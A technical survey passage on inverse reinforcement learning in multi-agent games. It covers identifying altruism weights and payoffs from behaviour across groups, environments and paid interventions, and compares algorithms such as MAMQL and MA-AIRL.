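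A generous choice can have several motives. Suppose someone takes 3 for themselves and 3 for the other person instead of 4 and 1. They may be an altruist who values the other's payoff at least half as much as their own, or they may simply dislike inequality. A second choice, between 3 and 5 or 4 and 3, helps to tell these motives apart. The altruist again gives up 1 so that the other gets 2 more, but someone who only dislikes inequality takes 4 and 3. Stanley and colleagues point out that a standard dictator game with a fixed total cannot separate the two motives, because giving more also reduces the gap. Dreber and colleagues' measure of altruism has the same problem.

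A choice that helps the other person may not show goodwill. In one of Stanley and colleagues' experiments, participants watched computer-controlled characters with fixed preferences. If one option paid a character 4 more and the other person 2 more, the selfish character took it, and so did the one that valued both payoffs equally. A competitive character (λ = −1) also took it, because it gained more than the other person did. These three characters would choose differently only if the options differed more in the other person's payoff than in the character's own. In simulations with random payoffs, the correlation between true and inferred altruism weights reached 0.89 after 24 choices.

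### Inferring altruism from several groups

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew how much money each outcome paid. An observer of drivers or cooks usually knows neither what each person wants nor how much they care about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to infer both by observing the same agents in different groups. They assume that agent i, in a group of n agents, has the reward

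R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ_k≠i r_k(s, a_k).

Each agent's reward is its intrinsic reward, which depends on the state and its own action, plus its altruism weight times the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards. With n agents, the game is zero-sum if every agent has a weight of −1 and a team game if every agent has a weight of n − 1.

In this model, the altruism term is nonstrategic within any one state, because the agent's current action has no effect on it. Altruism therefore makes no difference in a one-shot game. It does matter in a Markov game, because an agent can steer towards states that are better for the others. For example, a cook who passes a tomato to a colleague may get nothing immediately, but the colleague can then make soup.

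If the agents are in a logit quantal response equilibrium with known precision β, their behaviour satisfies

(1/β) ln π_i(a | s) = r_i(s, a) + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ_k≠i r̄_k(s) + γ E[V_i(s′) | s, a] − V_i(s).

Here r̄_k(s) is agent k's average intrinsic reward in state s, and V_i is agent i's expected future payoff, including the entropy bonus. An observer with recordings of only one group can choose almost any altruism weight λ_i and then adjust the intrinsic rewards to make the equations hold. Even if the observer knew the altruism weights, potential-based shaping would leave the intrinsic rewards ambiguous.

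Suppose that agent i joins a second group. The agent's λ_i and r_i stay the same, but the new partners behave differently, so the same action leads to different states. An adjustment to the rewards that explains the agent's behaviour in the first group may not explain it in the second. Changing partners is much like moving a single agent to an environment with different rules.

Villin and Dimitrakakis give an exact condition for how different the two groups of partners must be. Let T_a be the matrix of probabilities for moving between states when agent i takes action a and the first group follows its policies, and let T′_a be the same matrix for the second group. Placing I − γT_a beside I − γT′_a for each action, then stacking the results for all actions, gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The rank of this matrix must be 2|S| − 1, the highest possible. Adding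 a constant to the reward is then the only change that potential-based shaping can hide in both groups.

The theorem covers n + 1 agents who play in groups of n. If each agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the observer can identify every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, because each leaves out a different agent, so every agent appears in at least two.

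In the proof, if the observer used the wrong λ_i, the altruism term would change by different amounts in different states, and V_i could absorb only a constant. Changing r_i would not correct this, because the two groups would require different changes. The observer could rescale the partners' intrinsic rewards, but the rescaled rewards would no longer explain the partners' own behaviour.

The proof assumes that the partners want something for themselves. Suppose one partner wants only to help agent i and another wants only to hinder agent i. The two groups could meet the rank condition, but agent i's altruism would make no difference, so its weight could not be identified.

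### How the method works in practice

Real recordings give only estimates of the agents' policies, so Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two methods that use Bayesian inference. Both start with a probability distribution over possible rewards, altruism weights and precisions, then give higher probability to the combinations that best explain the recordings.

The direct method computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and calculates how likely the recorded actions would be under it. The two-step method first samples policies that could have produced each group's recordings, then scores a candidate set of rewards by how closely each agent's sampled policy matches a noisy best response to the others. The score is proportional to exp(−cΔ), where Δ is the largest gap between any agent's policy and its noisy best response, and c sets how strictly the method penalises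 deviations. Another version measures the gap by how much an agent could gain by changing policy.

Both methods were tested on random Markov games with 512 states and five actions. Three of four agents played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each method had 200 recordings in total, either divided among the groups or all taken from one group. The table gives the squared error in the inferred altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

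| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step method, gap measured by possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |

MAMQL, the inverse Q-learning algorithm that Haynam and colleagues tested on the four simulated cars, scored 0.855 after learning from only one group. The two-step method scored 0.024 after learning from several groups, so the difference combines the effects of a better algorithm and better data. With only one group, the two-step method scored 0.352, and its error in the intrinsic rewards was about seven times as large as with several.

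The allowed weights ran from −5 to 5. If the true weights and random guesses were both spread evenly over this range, guessing that every agent is selfish would score 0.5. MAMQL did worse, and the two-step method with one group did only slightly better. A score of 0.024 would mean a typical error of about 0.6, small enough to distinguish strong altruism from strong hostility but not mild altruism from selfishness.

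The direct method scored 0.059 with one group, which is surprising because the theory implies that one group is not enough. A likely explanation is that the methods used information beyond the recordings, because they restricted all intrinsic rewards to between 0 and 1. The true rewards were all exactly 0 or 1, so most of the alternatives that fit the behaviour would fall outside this range. The direct method was less reliable in a second set of games, which had four players at a time. It also took about 16 times as long as the two-step method to process several groups.

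The starting assumptions also mattered with several groups. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the initial distribution over rewards nearly flat, both methods struggled to infer altruism, and their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. So even when unlimited data would identify these quantities, 200 recordings may not be enough to estimate them well.

### Cooks who get in each other's way

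The second test was a simulated kitchen in which two of three cooks worked each shift. The first cook cared about delivering soup, the second about both cooking and delivering it, and the third about cooking it. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The methods received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among all three pairs.

| Error | Two-step method, three pairs | Two-step method, one pair | MAMQL, one pair |
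|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weights | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Intrinsic rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Remaining cook's payoff | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

For the last row, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one cook with an AI agent that acted on the inferred intrinsic rewards and an altruism weight they chose. They compared the remaining cook's payoff with what the cook would have earned alongside an agent that knew the true rewards. With data from three pairs, the two payoffs were close at every level of altruism, even though all of the recorded cooks had been selfish or hostile. With MAMQL's rewards, making the agent more altruistic did not raise the remaining cook's payoff and sometimes lowered it, because those rewards misrepresented what the cook wanted.

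This is good evidence that seeing several pairs helps to recover what each cook wants. It is weaker evidence about altruism, because the researchers set the agent's altruism weight themselves instead of using the inferred one. The altruism weights had a low error score, 0.008, but the true weights were all close to zero. If random guesses ranged from −5 to 5, assuming every cook was selfish would have scored even lower, below 0.003. The method could tell that no cook was strongly altruistic or hostile, but the score does not show that it detected the mild hostility.

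### Where the assumptions matter

In both tests, the simulated agents followed the model that the methods assumed, but real people may not. The model gives an agent the same altruism weight with every partner, whereas people often treat friends and rivals differently. The last-round choices in Reuben and Suetens's experiment show that concern can also change with a partner's latest action. An observer who fitted one weight to a reciprocator would get some average of how that person treats cooperative and uncooperative partners.

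The fixed weight and the assumption that everyone has the same precision also help to put different people's rewards on the same scale. If we dropped both assumptions, we could double one agent's intrinsic rewards, halve that agent's precision, double the agent's weights on others and halve their weights on the agent, all without changing anyone's behaviour. The size of an altruism weight would then mean very little, although its sign would still be informative.

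Agents must also know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. But someone who misjudges what a partner wants may do harm while trying to help, as the agent with MAMQL's rewards did. An observer would then underestimate the helper's altruism. Such mistakes are plausible even in simple settings. Stanley and colleagues found that people initially expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, when the opposite was true.

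Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the equilibrium is unique, but their theorem needs only that each group stays in one equilibrium, since the logit equations hold at every equilibrium. Multiple equilibria are more of a problem for the direct method, which may calculate a different equilibrium from the one the agents are in and so reject the true rewards. The two-step method avoids this by comparing the rewards with the recorded behaviour.

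The assumption that intrinsic rewards depend only on an agent's own action is harder to assess. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff depends on both players' actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the state can include such interactions. For example, the state could record what both players just did and reward them accordingly in the next step. This would also let the model represent tit-for-tat. If the state left out past actions, the model could not represent retaliation, and an observer might mistake selfish players' cooperation for altruism.

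However, the rank condition fails when the state includes past actions. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a player receives an extra 9 for cooperating but loses 10 in the following round. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, just as they did for the car entering and leaving the junction. Only the player controls their own past action, so the amounts cancel whoever the partner is, and changing partners cannot rule out this altered reward. The same happens whenever part of the state depends only on an agent's own moves, such as a car's position on an empty road. The observer might still recover the altruism weights in such games, but the theorem does not guarantee it, even for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

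## Which further observations would tell the candidate rewards apart?

Watching agents with new partners can rule out some candidate rewards, but often not all of them. Liu and Lin work out what else an observer needs to see. They study one player in a Markov game, such as a firm that decides each quarter whether to serve a market, and assume the observer knows the player's discount factor and the distribution of the noise in its choices. The observer can then learn about the reward from changes in how actions affect the state and from changes in how rivals behave, though neither kind of change can replace the other.

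### Changing how actions move the state

In the earlier junction example, a car's extra reward of 9 for entering and its loss of 10 on leaving one step later cancelled at γ = 0.9. They cancel however the other drivers behave, so recordings of the car with different drivers around it would not help tell the candidate rewards apart.

Now suppose that roadworks make half of all attempts to enter the junction fail. A driver who gains 9 from each attempt then suffers the later loss only half the time. That loss averages 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so each attempt brings a net gain of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. This driver has a stronger reason to try than a driver with the original reward, so the observer can tell them apart.

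The comparison works only if the 9 is a reward for trying to enter. If it is a reward for getting in, the amounts still cancel, and no change in the rules would reveal it. Liu and Lin exclude this case by assuming that payoffs depend only on the current state and the players' actions.

### Changing how rivals behave

Suppose a firm loses 5 whenever its rival is in the market and gains 2 whenever demand is strong, whatever the firm does. The table shows the average effect on the firm under three policies the rival might follow.

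| Rival's policy | Rival enters when demand is weak | Rival enters when demand is strong | Average effect, weak demand | Average effect, strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | −1 | −1 |
| B | 40% | 80% | −2 | −2 |
| C | 60% | 60% | −3 | −1 |

Under policies A and B, strong demand attracts the rival just often enough to cancel the gain. The firm has no reason to prefer either state, so it behaves like a firm that cares about neither demand nor its rival. Changing how actions move the state would not help tell the two firms apart, because the firm would still not care which state it was in. Under policy C, strong demand is worth 2 more each quarter, so the firm has a reason to steer towards it, perhaps by advertising.

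### Counting the environments

An effect like this can have a different value for each state and each combination of the rivals' actions. With M states and B combinations, that makes MB numbers. The effect stays hidden under a given policy if its average is the same in all M states, which is a set of M − 1 equations. After seeing E policies, the observer has at most E(M − 1) equations for the MB numbers. One number always stays free, because adding a constant to every payoff never changes behaviour. To determine the rest, the observer needs

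E ≥ (MB − 1)/(M − 1),

rounded up to a whole number. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer also needs at least two transition laws, meaning two sets of probabilities for how actions move the state.

With two states and one rival who has two actions, M = B = 2 and the formula gives three policies. If the firm also has two actions, the observer needs seven independent equations to find its eight payoffs up to a constant. Each combination of a policy and a transition law supplies two equations, so three policies under one law supply six. Further policies under the same law add nothing. Three suitable policies under two suitable laws supply twelve equations, of which seven are independent.

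The number of policies the observer needs grows quickly with the number of rivals. Five rivals with two actions each have 32 combinations of actions, so the observer needs at least 33 policies, even with many states. If the observer can assume that the rivals' effects on the firm add together, seven policies are enough when there are at least six states. Under the same assumption, one transition law can also be enough, but the observer then needs more policies.

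### Why identified does not mean measured

Liu and Lin prove that the policies can be arbitrarily close and still identify the payoffs. For example, a rival who enters 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time in three environments could provide enough independent equations. But the firm's incentives would barely differ between those environments, so the observer would need an enormous amount of data to detect a change in its behaviour.

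If the rivals' policies differ by at most about η between environments, the weakest signal about the payoffs is at most proportional to η. It shrinks faster when the payoff depends on several rivals in combination. Suppose that two rivals each enter independently half the time in one environment and 60% of the time in another, so η = 0.1. The probability that both enter rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Separate effects of the two rivals could account for 0.10 of that increase, so only the remaining 0.01, or η², can be used to learn what happens when both are present. With d rivals in combination, the signal shrinks like η^d, and the data needed grows like 1/η^(2d).

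More transition laws cannot make up for this. When the rivals' policies are similar, a nonstrategic payoff has nearly the same average in every state. A new law changes how the firm can move between states, but not how much it gains by moving.

Simulations by Liu and Lin show how quickly the information disappears as η falls. With one rival and 2,000 markets, reducing η from 0.4 to 0.02 widened the interval for a payoff comparison involving the rival from 0.30 to 8.77, while the interval for a comparison that did not involve the rival stayed at about 0.11. In another simulation, with two rivals and η = 0.093, the interval for a comparison involving one rival was about 17 times as wide as the interval for a comparison involving neither. The interval for a comparison that depended on both rivals jointly was 3,756 times as wide as the interval for a comparison involving neither.

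### What the airline data could and could not identify

Liu and Lin's data on American Airlines and Southwest have both problems. They divided the data by period and route length into six groups and treated each group as an environment. Their model has 12 states, which combine three levels of demand with whether each airline served the route in the previous quarter. Each airline has two actions, so American has 48 payoffs. The data supplied only 42 independent equations, and 47 were needed to determine everything except the constant.

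Part of the shortfall comes from including past actions in the state, which also caused problems when agents changed partners. If a candidate reward gives American a bonus for serving a route and subtracts it the following quarter, the two cancel in every group, regardless of changes in demand or Southwest's behaviour.

Even the identified comparisons were measured imprecisely. Among those involving Southwest, the most precise had the 52.7-unit interval reported earlier. Among the others, the most precise had an interval of 9.0, about as wide as the whole range of American's observed behaviour (8.9). The data were also consistent with a model in which Southwest had no effect on American's payoffs, but this is weak evidence that American ignores Southwest, because an effect would have been hard to detect with these data.

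Southwest's behaviour varied too little to tell the candidate rewards apart. Its policies appeared to differ between groups by 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the typical estimate of its behaviour in a given state rested on only eight observations, and correcting for sampling noise reduced the difference to 0.68. Liu and Lin tried five ways of defining the states and groups, and in three of them chance alone could explain the differences.

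Some of the remaining variation may not be usable either. The method assumes American's payoffs are the same in every group, but jet fuel cost 36% more in the later period. If Southwest's policy and American's costs changed together, the observer cannot attribute a change in American's behaviour to Southwest. Groups can also differ because they contain different kinds of routes, even if Southwest follows the same policy on every route of a given kind.

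An experimenter could create cleaner variation by paying the players. Liu and Lin show that small payments can, under certain conditions, shift the rivals' policies in whatever direction the observer needs. For example, a subsidy that draws Southwest onto more routes would change a rival's policy without changing the transition law.

### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

Payments can also measure a player's payoffs directly. Suppose an experimenter pays a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. Against a cooperator, the player will switch to cooperating once the payment passes 2, and against a defector once it passes 1. These thresholds equal the player's gains from defecting, in units of money.

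This simple test fails if the player is still learning, because past payments affect what the player does now. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) solve this problem for players with low regret. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single action in every round. They assume that regret over T rounds is at most C√T, for some constant C, so average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Many learning algorithms satisfy this condition, and the experimenter does not need to know which one a player uses.

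A player with low regret can still behave unpredictably for a while. If it has earned 100 more than it would have by playing any single action in every round, it can choose badly for many rounds before its regret becomes positive. The experimenter therefore cannot simply raise a payment and watch for when the player switches.

Zhang and colleagues call the experimenter the principal. In each round, the principal sets a payment for each of a player's actions and sends the player a private signal. The player then chooses an action without seeing the payments. The principal observes the choice, and the player receives the game's payoff plus the payment for that action.

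With a single player, the principal needs no signals. It first pays 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the player chose and raises the others to keep the total constant. If one action were clearly better on average with payments included, a player with low regret would choose it often, and the principal would keep lowering the payment for it. Over time, the average payments therefore cancel the differences in the player's payoffs between actions.

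For example, suppose we divide the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Against a cooperator, a player earns 0.6 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The average payments approach 1.2 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting. The difference of 0.4, or 2 in the original units, equals what the player gains by defecting.

With several players, the principal measures one player's payoffs at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for following the signal, which outweighs any payoff in the game, so they almost always comply. The principal can then measure the remaining player's payoffs against a combination of actions it has chosen, which avoids the averaging that made the airline payoffs so hard to measure.

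### How long it takes and what it costs

The principal can learn every payoff difference to within a chosen error. If ε is the error allowed in each payoff, after removing the nonstrategic component, the number of rounds is at most of the order

(n m³ N³ + n⁴ m⁴ N² C²) / ε².

Here n is the number of players, m is the largest number of actions any player has, and N is the number of combinations of all players' actions. Halving ε takes four times as many rounds. The number of players matters more, because N doubles with each additional player who has two actions. With ten such players, N is 1,024, and the first term contains N³.

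Zhang and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 if C = 1 and ε = 0.01. The number of rounds must also grow almost in proportion to nN, because each round reveals only one combination of actions.

The payments are large too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the principal pays about 1 per round to the player it is measuring and 2 to the other. Together that is about 15 per round in the original units, while the two players' combined earnings from the game itself never exceed 6. A better method might pay less, but Zhang and colleagues show that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens when the principal wants to learn about a situation that players normally avoid, so it has to pay somebody to create that situation every time.

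For a real market, the method is therefore more useful as a proof of what payments can reveal than as a practical experiment. It also assumes that players value the payments in the same units as their payoffs from the game.

### Learning by taking part

A player with no money to hand out can still learn about another player by experimenting with its own actions. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader chooses strategies by their Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the follower's response is likely to reveal its costs.

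The stag hunt shows why the leader's choice of strategy matters. Suppose that the follower has a precision of 4, and the leader wants to learn how much the follower gains by choosing the stag when the leader chooses the hare. The true value is −3. If the leader always chooses the hare, the follower chooses the stag only about six times in a million, so the leader learns almost nothing about the size of the loss. If the leader instead chooses the stag 60% of the time in some rounds and 90% in others, the follower chooses it 8% and 92% of the time, and the leader can calculate the value from these two rates. This takes about one five-hundredth as many observations for the same accuracy.

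But experiments can lower the leader's payoff. Always choosing the stag earns the leader about 3.9 per round, whereas choosing it 60% of the time earns only 1.4. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* therefore also develops a method that weighs the information gained against the payoff lost.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose main aim is to earn its own reward. One of their examples is a car that meets a pedestrian at a junction and has to work out where the pedestrian wants to go. The learner plays according to its current estimates, records how the other player responds, and finds the reward for that player that best explains the responses. It then adjusts its strategy to earn more and repeats the process.

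The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, two of which appear in the table. In the deception game, two cooperating agents, treated as one learner, try to hide a target from an adversary. In the navigation task, a robot and a person have to move around each other. The researchers trained both sides on the inferred rewards, then measured the reward each side earned under the true ones.

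| Total reward | True rewards known | Interactive method | Shared reward assumed | Fixed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, learner | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| Deception, adversary | −18.9 | −19.5 | −13.1 | −22.2 |
| Navigation, robot | −20.2 | −21.1 | −54.2 | −101.5 |
| Navigation, person | −13.0 | −13.2 | −38.1 | −41.4 |

The interactive method came close to the results with the true rewards. The other two methods did not, which suggests that interacting with the other player and allowing for different interests helps. However, earnings are a poor measure of whether an inferred reward is correct. In the deception game, both sides earned more when the method wrongly assumed that they shared a reward than when they knew the true ones.

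Mao and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges as it makes more updates, but they do not prove that it converges to the other player's true reward. Their derivation also makes the probability of a joint action depend on the sum of the two players' inferred rewards. This is a noisy version of joint maximisation and has the same weaknesses. The predictions do not depend on how the sum is divided between the players, and two selfish defectors would be mistaken for a team.

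### Can an intervention reveal the nonstrategic component?

Paying players for their own actions cannot reveal the nonstrategic component. In the team game made from the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets an extra 5 whenever the other defects, but the payments needed to make the player cooperate are still 2 and 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim to learn payoffs only up to this component. That is enough to predict how players will respond to new payments and to steer them towards an outcome the principal wants, but not to know which outcome the players themselves would prefer.

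To learn that, the experimenter has to give a player some influence over what the other does. For example, one player could choose, before the game, whether both must cooperate or both must defect. That player would give up a reward of up to 2 to have both cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma, but up to 3 to have both defect in the team game. In a Markov game, a change in a rival's policy can provide the same information if it gives the player a reason to move to another state, as policy C did for the firm.

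The constant added to every payoff would still be unknown, because it does not affect which outcome a player prefers. It does affect whether the player wants to play at all, so an experimenter could measure it by offering the player a known sum to leave.

Payments can also help to separate altruism from self-interest. When a player cooperates, the experimenter could pay the partner instead of the player. A payment of 1 to the partner makes cooperation more attractive by λ, the player's altruism weight. If a payment of 2 to the partner has the same effect as a payment of 1 to the player, then λ is 1/2. The partner's choices should not affect this payment, or the player might cooperate for strategic reasons.

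### When players know that someone is studying them

These experiments can mislead the observer if players expect the results to affect how others treat them later. Suppose an experimenter measures a player's gain from defecting for 1,000 rounds, then spends 10,000 rounds paying just enough to make the player cooperate. The true gain is 2, but the player refuses any payment below 3, as if the gain were 3. The player loses at most 1 per round during the first 1,000 rounds and earns an extra 1 per round during the next 10,000.

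The low-regret assumption rules out such a large deception, because the player's regret would grow in proportion to the number of payments it refused. But regret compares a player's earnings with what it could have earned from the payments it was offered. It doesn't account for better offers that different behaviour would have led to later. A player who thinks ahead may therefore accept high regret during the measurement. Zhang and colleagues' method would make this easier, because it uses a special signal in the rounds when it measures a player.

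Even a player with low regret can hide a small part of its payoffs. If it acts as if each payoff were up to ε higher than it is, it loses at most ε per round, and the principal cannot detect this as long as the total loss stays within the allowed regret. Any method therefore needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds.

The same problem can arise without payments. A pedestrian who knows that a car is learning may step out more boldly than usual to teach it to give way, and the car may then overestimate how much the pedestrian minds waiting. The observer could test for this by comparing how pedestrians behave around cars they believe are learning and cars they believe are not. If the cars drive the same way but the pedestrians behave differently, the difference comes from what they expect the car to learn.

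## Do learning algorithms recover incentives or only behaviour?

Machine-learning researchers usually test an inferred reward by training new agents on it and comparing them with the recorded agents. If the new agents behave similarly and earn about as much, they count the method as a success. But many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so an algorithm can do well on this test even if it has inferred the wrong reward.

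### From adversarial training to averaged values

An early method for complex games was MA-AIRL, from *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It trains a policy for each agent alongside a classifier that distinguishes the policies' actions from the recorded ones. The policies are trained to make this distinction harder, and the method derives the reward from the classifier's output. This requires retraining the policies repeatedly. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method also assumes the game has only one equilibrium.

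MAMQL, the method that Haynam and colleagues tested on four simulated cars, does without the classifier. An agent has to choose before it sees what the others do, so MAMQL learns a value for each of the agent's own actions, averaged over the others' actions:

Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ_a_−i π_−i(a_−i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i).

Here Q_i is the agent's total discounted payoff if the agents take a particular joint action now and then follow their policies. MAMQL assumes that each agent chooses actions with the logit probabilities used in quantal response equilibrium, so π_i(a_i | s) is proportional to exp(β Q̄_i(s, a_i)). Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward, again averaged over the others' actions:

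R̄_i(s, a_i) = Q̄_i(s, a_i) − γ E[V_i(s′)].

MAMQL finds the values using a loss function adapted from IQ-Learn, an earlier method for single agents. The loss falls when recorded actions have a higher averaged reward, and rises when the agents' current policies lead to states of high value. MAMQL passes the averaged reward of each recorded action through the function φ(x) = x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2. The loss therefore does not favour averaged rewards above 2, even where the true reward is larger, so the scale of the inferred rewards depends partly on the choice of φ.

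The last step is to find a reward R_i(s, a_i, a_−i) for every joint action. MAMQL fits these rewards so that their averages over the others' actions match R̄_i, and adds a regularisation penalty. There are far fewer averages than joint rewards, so many sets of rewards fit equally well, and the penalty determines which set MAMQL returns.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Suppose both players defect 75% of the time, which is the quantal response equilibrium at a precision of about 0.88. Cooperating then earns 0.75 on average and defecting earns 2. Suppose also that the algorithm has learned both averages exactly and that the penalty is the sum of the squared rewards, a common choice.

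| Row player, column player | True payoffs | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2.4, 2.4 |

The fitted rewards explain the players' behaviour perfectly, but they now make mutual defection the best outcome for both players. The penalty spreads each average over the joint actions in proportion to how often they occur, so common outcomes look good and rare ones look bad.

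### How MAMQL performed

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated games. In Gems, two agents on a grid have 45 moves to collect gems. Each earns 1 for a gem of its own colour and 6 for a purple gem, but they can collect purple gems only when both stand on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks each earn 10 whenever either delivers a soup. The third game is the four-way junction. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes.

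| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, extended to several agents | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Copying recorded actions | 4.35 to 4.55 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL came closest to the experts in every game, although in Overcooked it earned only about half their reward. It also learned faster. In Gems, it needed about 13,000 episodes to reach a good policy, compared with 45,000 for the extended version of IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL.

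These scores are weak evidence of whether a method has found the right mixture of motives. In Gems, the extended version of IQ-Learn typically went only for purple gems, yet it earned 79% of the experts' score. Overcooked cannot test the mixture because both cooks always receive the same reward.

Haynam and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards directly with the true ones. MAMQL's mean squared error was 3 to 300 times smaller than those of MA-AIRL and the extended IQ-Learn. This is better evidence, but a method can have much smaller errors than poor alternatives and still be inaccurate. Villin and Dimitrakakis, for instance, found large errors when they used MAMQL to estimate altruism from one group.

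All the experts were simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. In Gems, the researchers gave them an extra reward during training for approaching purple gems, so the experts did not learn from exactly the rewards MAMQL was meant to recover. Haynam and colleagues note that people may also have biases that the logit model cannot represent.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Copying recorded actions requires no theory of what the players want, but in some games it performs at least as well as methods that infer their rewards. Fu and colleagues showed this with Keep-Away, in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They measured regret, the most that either player could gain by changing only their own policy. Regret was 0.011 for the experts, 41.3 for random play and 0.032 for copying. Of the two methods that inferred rewards, an adversarial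 one similar to MA-AIRL had a regret of 0.033. The researchers' own method, which infers each agent's reward separately while holding the others' behaviour fixed, had a regret of 0.067.

They then applied their method to a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. They gave the method only behaviour from the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and they assumed that each driver's reward depends only on their own action.

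| Driver | Inferred reward for swerving | Inferred reward for going straight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Second | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Agents trained on these rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly, but the rewards make the first driver seem to enjoy giving way and remove the conflict between the drivers. Against a new driver who always swerves, the first driver should go straight and earn 1, but an agent trained on the inferred reward would swerve and earn 0.

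Fu and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in a simulated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from play against three rivals, then lowered the average value that each rival placed on the item. One version of their method represented the reward with a neural network. They gave another version the rules of the auction, so it had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item.

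| Source of the bidder's strategy | Payoff with original rivals | Payoff with new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against the original rivals, bidding based on the neural-network reward earned 87% of the payoff from using the true reward. Against the new rivals, it earned only 79%, no better than copying the old bids, which cannot adapt. Bidding based on the inferred valuation earned about 99%. This is good evidence that restricting the possible rewards helps when the restriction is correct, as it was here because the researchers knew the rules of the auction. An observer at a junction has no comparable rules for working out what drivers care about.

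They also suggest recording the same agent with a variety of partners, though they did not test this remedy. Villin and Dimitrakakis's results with several groups of cooks support it.

Fu and colleagues also propose a formal standard for rewards that remain valid with new partners. For every policy π_−i that the others might follow, the highest payoff available under the inferred reward R_i should be close to the highest available under the true reward R_i\*:

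|max R_i(π_i, π_−i) − max R_i\*(π_i, π_−i)| < ε,

where each maximum is over the player's own policies π_i. The trouble is that this compares payoffs and not choices. A reward of 1 for going straight and 0 for swerving meets the standard when the truth is the exact reverse, because the maximum is 1 in both cases. The standard also rejects a reward that is wrong only in its nonstrategic component, even though the error would never affect the player's choices. For predicting behaviour, it would be more useful to measure how much the player would lose, under the true reward, by acting on the inferred one.

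### When someone departs from the recorded play

Even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour can fail if another player does something new. Suppose two players follow grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9. They always cooperate with each other, so an algorithm could fit the recordings perfectly with a policy that always cooperates, even after a defection. A partner who defected in every round would earn 14 against a real grim-trigger player but 50 against the copy. Cooperating earns 30 against either, so the partner has a reason to defect only against the copy.

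Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use two measures to separate these problems. The value gap is the most that any player loses when everyone follows the learned policies instead of the experts'. The regret gap is the difference between the regret of the learned policies and that of the experts' policies. Write J_i(E) and J_i(L) for player i's payoff when everyone follows the experts' policies or the learned ones, and J_i(E, d) and J_i(L, d) for the payoff when player i alone makes a deviation d. What the player gains by deviating from the learned policies is then

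J_i(L, d) − J_i(L) = [J_i(L, d) − J_i(E, d)] + [J_i(E, d) − J_i(E)] + [J_i(E) − J_i(L)].

In the grim-trigger example, where d is constant defection, this becomes 20 = 36 − 16 + 0. The last term is zero because the copy matches the recorded behaviour. The 36 comes from how the experts and the copy would respond to a defection, and the recordings contain no defections.

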